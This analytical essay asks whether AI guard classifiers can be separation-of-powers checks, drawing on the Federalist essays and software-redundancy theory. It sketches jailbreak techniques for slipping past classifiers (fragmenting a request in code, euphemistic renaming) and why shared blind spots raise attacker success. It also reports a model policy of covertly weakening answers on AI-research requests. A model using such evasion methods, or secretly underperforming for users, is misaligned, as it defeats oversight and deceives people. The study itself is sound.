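# Whether a Guard Classifier Without Interests of Its Own Can Be a Check in the Separation-of-Powers Sense

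## What is a guard classifier, and what did Madison mean by a check?

A guard classifier, or guard, is a program separate from a large language model that scores the model's inputs or outputs for harm and can block them. The language model is the guarded model, and the company that trains it is the developer. In most cases the developer also trains the guard. Developers added guards because models trained to refuse dangerous requests can still be made to answer them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers word to get around that training. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, now runs guards on every request to its strongest public models.

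Developers often describe guards as independent safeguards. An engineer may mean only that the guard and the model do not fail on the same cases. In politics, a court or legislature is independent if it can resist another power-holder. James Madison, one of the chief framers of the United States Constitution, gave the classic account of how it does so, which relies on officials who want to defend their own offices. A guard has no interests of its own, so it is unclear whether it can be a check in Madison's sense and, if it can, on whom.

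### One request through a guarded system

Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard with two parts, one for the prompt and one for the answer. Both are language models that the team fine-tuned (trained further on one narrow task) to judge harm. The team began with a list of rules in plain English. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry and restrict purifying restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse then wrote example questions and answers, both permitted and restricted, and the team trained the guard on these and on translated, paraphrased and disguised copies.

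Anthropic calls the list of rules a "constitution", which could be confusing in a report about the separation of powers. The list is a content policy that the company wrote and can rewrite, and it creates no obligations from the company to anyone else.

Suppose a user wants a recipe for a dangerous substance and expects a plain question to fail. He splits the question into fragments, scatters them through some computer code, and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it with brackets between the letters. The input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers. Because the prompt looks like code, it may well get a low score and go through.

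The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁…tₖ), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (y = 1) given the k tokens so far. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. It can't take back text that has already reached the user's screen, so a guard that correctly flags a harmful answer late has partly failed.

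Attacks of this kind got past the 2025 design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that an output classifier given only the answer can miss harm when the answer's meaning depends on the prompt, for instance when the user has told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt.

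They then made the guard cheaper with a probe, a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to each next token. In the version they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and a running average keeps one odd word from setting off an alarm. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which the team fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

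final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An exchange that crosses the first threshold only gets a closer look, so the developer can set that threshold low. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

What happens after a block has also changed. In the 2025 design, the answer stopped. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the system usually reruns the blocked request on a weaker Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Some requests get no second model. On Opus 5 and 5.5, the guard outright blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus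 5*. On all these models, the guard also scores whatever the model takes in from files, web searches and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

A guard can make two kinds of error. A missed harm is a harmful exchange that it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless exchange that it blocks. Lowering a given guard's threshold reduces missed harms but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Whether an exchange counts as either error depends on whose idea of harm is used. Anthropic tells users that its restrictions on Fable 5 are intentionally broad and that it does not recommend the model for professional biology research. If a virologist's honest question is sent to the weaker model, that is a false alarm by her standards, but the guard may have applied the company's policy exactly.

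### Tyranny, parchment and ambition

Madison wrote for New York newspapers early in 1788, under the pen name Publius, to win support for the proposed federal constitution. One of the main objections to the document was that it mixed the legislative, executive and judicial departments instead of keeping them apart. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison accepted the principle behind the objection. He wrote that the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person or many people hold them, and whether or not they were elected.

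Madison then argued that the critics had misread the principle. They relied on the French philosopher Montesquieu, whose model was the constitution of England, where the king could veto any law and appointed the judges. Madison inferred that Montesquieu accepted departments having a "partial agency" in each other's work, and objected only when whoever held the whole power of one department also held the whole power of another. He went through the American state constitutions and found none that kept the departments wholly apart. Maryland's constitution declared without qualification that the three powers ought to be forever separate, but it let the legislature appoint the governor.

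So Madison's independent departments still need some part in each other's business, because otherwise they could not stop each other. In *The Separation of Powers*, the political scientist Yuval Levin argues that this mixing has to stay marginal, so that each branch has some modest means of restraining the others but no real share in their work.

Two days later, in *The Federalist 48*, Madison argued from experience that writing down the limits of each department was not enough to enforce them. He called such written limits "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution declared the three departments separate, yet Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, and some of them for keeping their posts, so nobody was likely to resist when the legislature took over their powers. In Pennsylvania, an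 official council compared the government's conduct with the constitution and found that the legislature had broken it repeatedly, including by changing judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

Madison was an advocate, and the two states he picked are weak evidence for a general law of politics. He also conceded that the war might explain some of Pennsylvania's breaches. But his explanation of how a legislature gains power does not depend on the number of examples. A legislature controls the money, and because its powers have vague limits, it can "mask under complicated and indirect measures" what it takes from the other departments. Madison used "encroachment" to mean taking over or weakening powers that belong to another body.

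Madison set out his remedy in *The Federalist 51*, published on 6 February. Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but modern editors attribute it to Madison on internal evidence. Madison held that each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should depend on them as little as possible for their pay. The chief safeguard against a gradual concentration of power was to give the people who run each department the "necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. An officeholder who wants to keep his own power will guard the rights of his office, and the public benefits whether or not he is a good man.

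Madison qualified that famous line in the same essay. He made an exception for judges, whom other officials may choose, because the work needs rare qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever chose them. (Hamilton made a fuller case for the courts in *The Federalist 78*.) Madison also doubted that the power to block something was enough. The strongest defense he could think of was an absolute veto for the executive, but the executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

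### What makes something a check

Loose use of the phrase "separation of powers" makes the comparison with guards look easier than it is. In *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argues that the phrase covers six different rules, each forbidding one of the three branches to exercise the power of one of the others. He points out that separation in this sense has nothing to do with checks and balances. For example, a rule that courts may not legislate divides up the work but gives the courts no means of stopping anyone.

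Each rule also has its own justification. Sunstein defends keeping prosecution away from the legislature because a citizen then has two layers of protection: one body must make the act a crime and another must decide to prosecute. He wants courts to have the last word on what the law means partly because an executive that rules on its own regulations is judging its own case. He would bar judges from making law because they lack the knowledge and accountability for it. He insists that all of this rests on judgments about how institutions with certain incentives and capacities are likely to behave, not on logic, and with a lazy or corrupt executive, a second layer could be worse than not having one.

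A guarded system divides work, since one program answers and another scores the answer. It also has a version of Sunstein's two layers, because an answer reaches the user only if the model gives it and the guard lets it pass. But Sunstein's second layer is valuable because the executive brings "its own incentives and traditions" to the decision. In a guarded system, one developer usually writes the policy, runs the guard that applies it and handles complaints. Anthropic also decides which organisations get looser limits, through verification programs for security and life-science work. If the parallel with government holds, all three powers are in the same hands. The word "tyranny" does not fit, since a company that sells a service does not govern its customers and they can leave. Still, dividing work between two programs does not show that anyone's power meets resistance.

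Madison did not list what a check requires, and we need such a list to judge whether a guard classifier can be one. Five properties can be drawn from the three essays, some closer to his words than others.

| Property | What it requires | Basis in the essays |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Someone behind the check has a reason to resist | "Personal motives", in No. 51 |
| Power to block | The check can stop or limit what the other body does | "Constitutional means", in No. 51, with the veto as the example |
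| Security against removal | The body under the check cannot easily choose, starve or dismiss it | The demands on appointment, pay and tenure in Nos. 48 and 51; the name is a reconstruction |
| Information | The check can find out that an encroachment is under way | A reconstruction from the remark on masked measures in No. 48 |
| Accountability elsewhere | The check answers to someone other than the body it checks | A reconstruction from what No. 51 says about dependence on the people |

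A check needs information, because nobody can resist what they have not noticed. Madison thought the most dangerous department was the one best able to hide its moves.

Accountability fits least well, because judges with permanent tenure answer to almost nobody from day to day. But Madison did say that dependence on the people is the primary control on government and that everything else is an extra precaution. He also distrusted any guardian whose will was independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, because it might side with the oppressors as easily as with their victims. He would not have been satisfied with a check that was independent of the body it checked but also depended on no one else.

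A guard classifier cannot block an answer by itself. It produces a number, and other software, which the developer also controls, turns that number into a block. In the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have broken the guard completely, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a fault in the surrounding software. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterward.

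Levin would object to treating a guard classifier as a possible check. He writes that a system of government "is not a machine but an arrangement of people", and a guard is a machine. If he is right, no guard is a check by itself, and it is at most an instrument of people who are. The objection has force, but it leaves open whose instrument the guard is, and the reply to it depends on whom the guard is supposed to restrain.

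### The user, the model and the developer

Each of the five properties holds only in relation to a particular party. Burglars can't dismiss a night watchman, for example, but the owner of the warehouse can. Which of the properties a guard classifier has also depends on the party, and there are three parties to consider.

Against the user, a guard meets most of the conditions on the list. It can block him, and he cannot retrain it, move its threshold or switch it off. Anthropic offers users a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", but turning it off only makes the conversation pause after a block, and the guard runs either way. The guard answers to the developer rather than to the user. It has no motive itself, but the developer has one, which is to keep its product from helping someone build a weapon. Even so, calling the guard a check adds little here. Madison wrote that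 a government must first be able to control the governed and then be made to control itself. His checks were meant for the second task, while a guard over users belongs to the first, along with locks and policemen.

The guarded model is an odder case, because Anthropic's published guards are designed to stop misuse by people. Sharma and colleagues note, however, that new rules could extend the method to misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. In an ordinary conversation, the model has no control over who made the guard or whether it keeps running. The developer has authority over both the model and the guard, and good reason to want the guard to work, so it provides the motive and security, as it does when the guard checks a user.

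The doubts about the guard model concern the information it uses and how closely it is related to the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues protected one Claude model with a classifier made from another Claude model and a probe on the protected model's own activations. Related models may share blind spots, so the guard and the protected model could fail together. We can take this engineering concern seriously without deciding whether a language model has anything like ambition.

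The reasons that supported the other two cases don't hold for the developer. The developer chose the guard, pays for it, sets its threshold and can remove it. In the usual arrangement, only the developer oversees the guard, and any motive behind it is also the developer's. Jefferson complained that Virginia's judges depended on the legislature for their living. A guard depends on its developer for its existence, and it lacks the permanent tenure that Madison expected to free judges from such dependence over time.

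In June 2026, for example, researchers and policy experts were protesting within hours of the release of Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. They objected to one paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic discloses safety information. According to that paragraph, the model would deliberately give weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic soon apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. The programmer Simon Willison recorded this on his blog in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, where he welcomed the change and added that the company should have dropped the whole category. Anthropic kept it, and requests about a narrow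 set of such tasks still trigger the guard on Fable 5.

The safeguard applied the developer's policy to users and would have kept doing so. The resistance came from people outside the company. Some of them had a motive because the hidden limit affected their work, and Anthropic could not fire them, but they had no power to block anything. They learned of the limit from a paragraph in Anthropic's own system card, so a developer that published a vaguer card might have faced no protest.

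A developer could reasonably reply that a company can bind itself. Sharma and colleagues did their work under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of commitments about dangerous capabilities, and a company that breaks public commitments loses customers, staff and perhaps the goodwill of regulators. The prospect of those losses may well restrain a developer, but the restraint then comes from the people who would respond to a breach. The commitment on its own is a parchment barrier, because the company that wrote it can amend it.

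A guard set up against dangerous users can even make outside scrutiny harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private test questions because Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

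## How much protection does a second layer add as plain redundancy?

To an engineer, an independent safeguard is a form of redundancy, in which several parts do the same task so that the system still works if one fails. Here the task is to keep harmful answers from reaching users, and the two layers are the model's refusals and the guard's blocks. On this view, protection depends on how often each layer misses a harmful request and how often both miss the same one, not on whether the guard has interests.

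### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could work reliably when its parts sometimes fail. His simplest answer was to build three copies of the machine, give them the same input, and feed their outputs into a "majority organ," which outputs whatever at least two of the copies agree on.

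Suppose each copy errs with probability η, independently of the others. At least two of them then err together with probability 3η² − 2η³. For copies that err 1% of the time, that is about 0.03%. But the majority organ can fail too. If it does so with probability ε, the error rate of the whole is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 0.1%, this comes to about 0.13%, and most of the remaining errors come from the part that counts the votes. A system whose output passes through a single final part can't be more reliable than that part. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines. Guards also have a final part, the software that turns a score into a block, and the fault in Anthropic's 2025 tests was in that software.

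Von Neumann assumed that failures are independent. Without that assumption, the best bound he could guarantee was ε + 3η, which is worse than the error rate of a single copy. He also assumed that a part fails at the same rate whatever its inputs are, which he called "an unrealistic assumption" near the end of the lectures.

The assumption that layers fail independently is even less realistic for software. A worn relay fails now and then, but a program with a design fault fails every time it receives the input that triggers the fault, and so does every copy of that program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that identical copies give no guarantee against design faults. Running the same guard twice on the same text therefore adds almost no protection. A useful second layer has to be a different program that fails on different inputs.

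### When both layers miss

Suppose the model wrongly answers a share p1 of harmful requests, and the guard would let through a share p2. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is p1·p2. If p1 and p2 are both 1%, that share is 0.01%. Out of a million harmful requests, 100 would get past both layers, compared with 10,000 if either layer were used alone.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this product is usually too optimistic. They imagined the population of all programs that programmers might write to one specification. For any input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on it, so θ(x) measures how hard x is. If we draw two programs at random from this population, the chance that both fail on a particular x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that come up in use gives

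P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The term (E[θ])² is the product that independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. So two teams can work without exchanging a word and still produce programs that fail together more often than chance would give, as experiments with programmers have since found.

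Programs written separately can still have linked failures, which Eckhardt and Lee explain with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but one landing tails is evidence for the condition that favours tails. In the same way, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard.

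The effect can be large. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical but plausible case in which programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs and a majority vote decides the output. With the spread of difficulty they chose across inputs, it took seventeen programs to get the failure rate below one in a billion. A designer who assumed the programs failed independently would have thought five were enough.

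In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs made by different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each method, A or B, has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, which makes the joint failure rate lower than the product. This version suits a guarded system better, because training a model to refuse and training a classifier to score text are different methods.

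Suppose the model and the guard each miss 1% of harmful requests. The joint miss rate depends on where those misses fall:

| Where the misses fall | Product | Covariance | Both miss, on average | Both miss, on the worst requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with a 1% chance on every request | 0.01% | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| On the same hard 2% of requests, where each layer misses half independently | 0.01% | +0.49% | 0.5% | 25% |
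| On a different hard 2% for each layer | 0.01% | −0.01% | 0 | 0 |

If the two layers share their hard cases, both miss a quarter of that hard 2%, or 0.5% of all harmful requests. The second layer then halves the number that get through, from 10,000 in a million to 5,000. A developer who assumed the misses were independent and multiplied the two rates would have expected 100. If the hard cases don't overlap at all, each layer catches everything the other misses.

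For a guard, the last column matters most. The averages assume that requests arrive in fixed proportions, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that a program's measured reliability holds only for the environment where it was measured. Sensor readings in a reactor occur regardless of whether its protection software handles them correctly, but someone who wants a weapon recipe looks for the requests that the guard gets wrong. He can also make an easy request hard by disguising it, as with the fragments hidden in code. Once he finds the shared hard cases, the joint miss rate is 25%, and ten separate attempts would give him at least one success about 94% of the time.

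A developer can't tell from the two miss rates alone which row of the table applies. Littlewood and colleagues say engineers have to measure the dependence between two programs. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Measuring takes many tests. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, a tester needs about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure. Engineers completed such a test for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. A developer that wanted the same confidence in a joint miss rate of no more than 0.01% would need about 46,000 harmful requests in a row without a joint miss, and the result would hold only for attackers whose requests resembled those in the test set.

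A second layer can also be very different from the first and still add little protection. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two programs made by very different methods can be less reliable together than two made by the better method. In the example above, a guard that missed 60% of the model's hard cases would leave a joint miss rate of 0.6%, however well it did on everything else.

### Three ways to combine two layers

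These calculations all assume that either layer can block an answer by itself, so a harmful answer gets out only if both miss it. Littlewood and colleagues use the same arrangement as their basic case, a reactor with two separate protection channels, each of which can order a shutdown on its own.

A second layer also adds false alarms. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and these errors are independent, the two together block 1.99%. A developer usually limits the share of ordinary traffic that the guard may block. To stay within that limit, it may have to raise the thresholds, and then each layer misses more harmful requests than it did alone. The product p1·p2 therefore overstates the gain if p1 and p2 come from tests in which each layer alone was allowed to block up to the full limit.

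Instead of giving each layer a veto, the developer can average their scores. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, both count equally, and the system blocks any answer with an average above 0.6. If one layer scores an answer at 1 and the other at 0, the average is 0.5 and the answer goes through. In general, a layer keeps a veto under averaging only if its weight is larger than the threshold. But averaging also reduces the effect of one layer's odd mistake, so the developer may be able to lower the threshold. The system can then catch answers that both layers score as only mildly suspicious.

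The developer can also consult the second layer only when the first one flags something, and block only if the second agrees. This saves computing and prevents many false alarms, but a harmful answer now gets out if either layer clears it. If each layer independently misses 1% of harmful answers, 1.99% get through, compared with 1% for one layer alone. The usual remedy is to set the first layer's threshold for flagging very low, so that it clears almost nothing harmful. Some older fault-tolerant software has a similar weakness in a design called a recovery block. A second program runs only after a test has rejected the first program's result, so a wrong result that passes the test stands.

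Anthropic's two-stage guard combines the last two methods, since its probe decides what the second classifier sees and the system then weighs both scores. Neither stage has a guaranteed veto, but the guard as a whole has one over the model's answers, because the model can't overrule it. So "a second layer" has a guaranteed veto only if it means the whole guard behind the model, rather than the second stage inside the guard.

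Adding more guards doesn't always increase protection. Eckhardt and Lee found that if more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, adding programs to a majority vote makes failure on that input more likely. If 60% of possible guards would miss a disguised request, three guards drawn at random would miss it about 65% of the time when they decide by majority, but about 22% of the time when any one of them can block the request.

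### When people rely on the other layer

The formulas also treat p1 and p2 as fixed, which assumes that adding a second layer leaves the first unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for relays but not for people. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could leave the sites less secure.

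Sagan gave three reasons. One fault can disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. Guards may slacken because they expect colleagues to catch what they miss, which he called social shirking. And people who feel well protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as redundant technical components that don't affect each other's performance. He thought this applied to almost any job where safety or security depends on how many people do it.

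Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended an approach based on risk assessment. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, and shirking made that effect worse, but overcompensation did not cause any backfiring. This is modest support for two of Sagan's three reasons, because a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions.

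A guard classifier is much more like a technical component than a human guard is. Having no interests is an advantage here, because the classifier doesn't become less effective just because the model is also trained to refuse. But the people responsible for each layer can still rely on the other. The team that trains the model might put less effort into refusals because the guard will catch the rest, and the team that runs the guard might raise its threshold because the model already refuses most harmful requests. Either decision could be sensible on its own. If both miss rates rose from 1% to 10% as a result, two independent layers would together let through 1% of harmful requests, the same as either layer alone before the change. This example is hypothetical and isn't a finding about any particular developer, but a published miss rate for the guard alone would not reveal the problem.

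### Is the separation of powers itself redundancy?

If the separation of powers is just a form of redundancy, then a good enough second layer is a check, whatever its motives. The political scientist Martin Landau defended that premise in *Public Administration Review* in 1969. He began with a flight that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed safely and later told him that other features of the aircraft had made up for the damage. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is very redundant. Administrative reformers tended to treat duplication and overlap in government as waste, but he argued that they make government more reliable too. He counted the separation of powers as this kind of redundancy, along with federalism, the two houses of Congress, the veto and judicial review.

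Separation of powers gives a good deal of protection through redundancy alone. A badly drafted bill has to pass two houses and get past a president, and a court may still strike it down, so other bodies can catch one body's honest mistake. Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51* that dividing power between the states and the national government gives the people's rights a "double security".

The comparison fits two houses that vote on the same bill, which do one task twice, better than it fits a court and a legislature. Those mostly do different work, and Sunstein's case for keeping them apart rests on that difference. More fundamentally, redundancy protects against parts that fail, while Madison was worried about one power-holder weakening the others. Right after the phrase about double security, he explained that the different governments "will control each other". Spare parts can't do this.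 A backup hydraulic line, for example, can't stop an airline from removing it to save weight, though pilots, mechanics or a regulator might.

The difference shows up in the arithmetic as well. The product p1·p2 assumes that the second layer is always there. Suppose instead that it is switched off for a share q of harmful requests, unrelated to how hard they are. With independent misses, the joint miss rate becomes

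p1 × [(1 − q)·p2 + q]

With both miss rates at 1% and q at 10%, the joint miss rate is about 0.11%, or eleven times the rate with the guard always on. Improving the classifier hardly helps, because nearly all the missed harm occurs while the guard is off. Even a perfect guard, with p2 at zero, would leave a joint miss rate of 0.1%. The guard also can't keep q low, since a developer that no longer wants it can set q to 1.

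## Does a check need a will of its own?

Madison wanted each department to have a will of its own so that it would resist attempts by the others to weaken it. A guard that its developer can switch off seems to fail this requirement completely. But the federal courts can block the acts of the other departments, and Hamilton described them as having no will. If the courts can check Congress without wanting anything, perhaps a guard can check its developer in the same way.

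### Judgment without will

In *The Federalist 78*, Hamilton wrote that the executive holds the sword, while the legislature holds the purse and makes the rules. The judiciary controls neither sword nor purse, so he said it has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to have its judgments carried out.

Hamilton still expected the courts to restrain the legislature. A constitution may forbid a legislature to pass some laws, such as a bill of attainder, which declares a named person guilty without a trial. Someone has to refuse to apply such laws, and he gave that task to judges. Critics objected that this set judges above the people's representatives. Hamilton replied that it only set the people above both, because the constitution is the people's own instruction and a judge has to follow it when a statute conflicts with it.

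Hamilton used "will" to mean a preference about what the law should be. A judge who exercises will instead of judgment substitutes his own preference for the legislature's. By this standard, a guard is close to an ideal judge, because it scores text against a policy and has no opinion on whether the policy is wise.

The rest of the essay is largely about will in another sense. Hamilton thought that the judiciary's weakness left it in constant danger of being "overpowered, awed or influenced" by the other branches, so he called permanent tenure indispensable. He argued that judges who needed reappointment by the executive or the legislature would try to please whichever branch held that power. If both had a say, judges would avoid offending either, and if the people chose, judges would court popularity. He wrote that judges need an "uncommon portion of fortitude" to enforce a constitution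 that most of the public wants to break. In his next essay, No. 79, he argued for protecting judges' pay because "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

Hamilton's judge does have a will, and tenure and salary are meant to keep other people from controlling it. The two *Federalist* essays disagree less than their best-known lines suggest. A judge should want to stand by her ruling when powerful people dislike it, without wanting a particular law.

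A guard lacks both kinds of will. In one respect this makes it sturdier than a judge, because nobody, including the developer's sales department, can intimidate it into changing its scores. But the developer can still overpower it, and it cannot refuse, resign or publish a dissent as a judge can.

Hamilton also saw that a check can work without anyone using it. Legislators who expect the courts to obstruct an unjust bill will soften it in advance, but only if that is easier than getting rid of the obstacle. A guard can similarly deter a user, who may not bother with a request he expects it to block. It is less likely to deter a developer, which can usually change the guard's settings more easily than its own plans.

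Courts and guards both rely on others to enforce their decisions, so this reliance alone can't disqualify a guard as a check. Hamilton's objection to dependence was narrower. He thought courts were no danger to liberty on their own but a grave one if united with another branch, and he considered a court united with any branch it depended on, even if the two were separate in name. By his standard, a guard that runs as a separate program under the developer's control is separate from the developer in name only.

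Someone could still argue that a body is qualified to be a check because it lacks interests. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen came close to this view. Ferejohn and Hills recount in *Blank Checks, Insufficient Balances* that he thought a constitutional court was the best guardian of a constitution, partly because it was neutral between the legislature and the executive, the two bodies most likely to upset the constitutional order. The German jurist Carl Schmitt wanted the president to be the guardian, and doubted that parliaments or courts could restrain a president in a crisis.

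Kelsen had a good reason to trust a neutral court's rulings, but neutrality doesn't explain how the court survives when its rulings are unwelcome. He had sat on Austria's constitutional court, and he lost his seat after a 1929 constitutional reform ended its judges' life tenure.

### Montesquieu's passive judge

The judges Montesquieu describes in *Spirit of Laws* are an even better match for a classifier. He wrote that a nation's judges are only "the mouth that pronounces the words of the law", "mere passive beings" ("inanimate beings" in the French; the English is from the 1752 text) who can soften neither the law's force nor its rigour. He wanted judgments to follow the exact letter of the law, because people would not know their obligations if judgments were only a judge's private opinion.

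But Montesquieu called judges the mouth of the law to explain why some other body had to be able to show mercy, not to describe a check. The law might be too harsh in a particular case, and the judges could do nothing about it, so he gave the noble chamber of the legislature the power to moderate the sentence. His courts were also temporary. Citizens drawn from the body of the people would sit only for as long as the work required.

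Montesquieu called the judiciary "in some measure next to nothing" and looked elsewhere for something to regulate the other two powers. He chose the nobles, who would have a strong interest in defending their privileges because the people envied those privileges. He also distrusted that interest, so on tax laws, where nobles had most to gain from corruption, he let them reject what others had decided but not make or amend the laws. He gave the executive the same limited share in legislation so that it could protect its own powers.

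A guard also has only the power to reject, since it can stop an answer but can't write a policy. On Montesquieu's account this is no defect, because the power to reject was enough for both the nobles and the king. But their own interests would lead them to use that power to defend themselves, and the guard has no such interests.

*Montesquieu's Day in Court*, a 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how far American courts have moved from Montesquieu's model. It draws on the political scientist Michael Zuckert, who found that Montesquieu's judiciary was essentially a jury, could not judge the laws themselves, and had no part in the system of checks and balances. That judiciary also settled disputes only between individuals, so nobody could have used it to sue the government. Hamilton repeated Montesquieu's description of the judiciary as weak, but applied it to a court that could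 strike down statutes.

According to the same note, Lukas van den Berge reads the passage differently. He holds that the mouth metaphor means only that judges have a task of their own, not that they work mechanically. On the mechanical reading, Montesquieu's judge is not a check, so he is no precedent for the guard. Van den Berge's reading doesn't provide a precedent either, because it denies that the judge is mechanical.

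It is also doubtful whether anything can be a pure mouth of the law. Laurence Claus, whose criticism appears in *Montesquieu's Day in Court*, argues that Montesquieu mistook English judging for mere fact-finding, although English judges also developed the law through their decisions. A guard does something similar by accident. Its developer trains it on examples of a written policy, and when a request doesn't closely resemble any of them, the outcome depends on how the classifier happens to generalise. This in effect extends the policy, although nobody chose the extension and the guard will not defend it.

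### Officials who follow their party

Critics have since questioned Madison's assumption that people who hold an office will want to defend it. In *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that officials seldom gain much from making their own branch more powerful. Voters reward a member of Congress for policies they like, and few care which branch carried the policies out.

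Levinson and Richard Pildes then argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that competition between the branches depends mainly on which parties control them. Congress tends to resist a president of the other party, but most of the rivalry disappears when one party controls both branches, even though their constitutional powers have not changed. The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* reported that the article caused controversy months before publication because it attacked a doctrine familiar even to schoolchildren.

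Ferejohn and Hills argue that Congress has ample powers to check the president but has to be induced to use them, because its members win their seats in particular states and districts and have good reasons to leave defending Congress to others. Presidents of both parties, meanwhile, keep pressing to expand their own powers. Barack Obama, for example, relied on broad executive powers that he had promised as a candidate to give up. Ferejohn and Hills conclude that Madison's plan did not work out very well, but think modest institutional changes could repair it.

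Madison's account can survive in a weaker form if some officials are loyal to their institution, and there is evidence that some are. In March 2004, White House officials asked John Ashcroft, the Republican attorney general, to reauthorise a domestic surveillance program while he was in intensive care. He refused because he thought the program was legally flawed. In 2011, two Obama appointees, Jeh Johnson at the Defense Department and Caroline Krass at the Justice Department, told the president he needed authorisation from Congress to continue air strikes in Libya. Johnson and Krass had a motive to resist him but no veto, and he continued the strikes.

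Congress has also defended itself. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 cut the number of House committees from 48 to 19 and Senate committees from 33 to 15, to help Congress oversee a growing executive. Many members gave up committee posts as a result. The political scientist Eric Schickler studied 42 changes in the organisation of Congress between 1889 and 1990, and found that the interests of Congress or of one of its chambers helped motivate at least nine.

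These examples show that institutional loyalty exists, but not that it is common. The clearest cases in Congress are decades old, and an official who talks about the dignity of his branch may be serving his party. Loyalty also depends on whom the institution selects, how long they stay, and what their colleagues expect of them, so it doesn't come automatically with an office. According to *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Madison's model and the party-based one both overlook conflicts within a party, which can keep the branches apart even when that party controls them all.

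The scholars in this dispute disagree about whether resistance comes from branches, parties or factions, but none of them suggests that legal powers are enough when nobody wants to use them. This counts against the idea that a check needs no motive. It also gives reason to doubt that putting the guard in a separate department of the company will be enough to create that motive.

An unmotivated Congress can leave its powers unused for years, but a guard needs no motive to apply its rule and scores every exchange that reaches it. The guard's lack of motive matters when somebody wants to change the rule.

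### When a veto adds nothing

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding a veto player usually makes change harder. But under his absorption rule, a new veto player adds no constraint if its preferences lie within the range that existing veto players already cover. If there is only one existing veto player, for example, a second with the same preferences adds no constraint.

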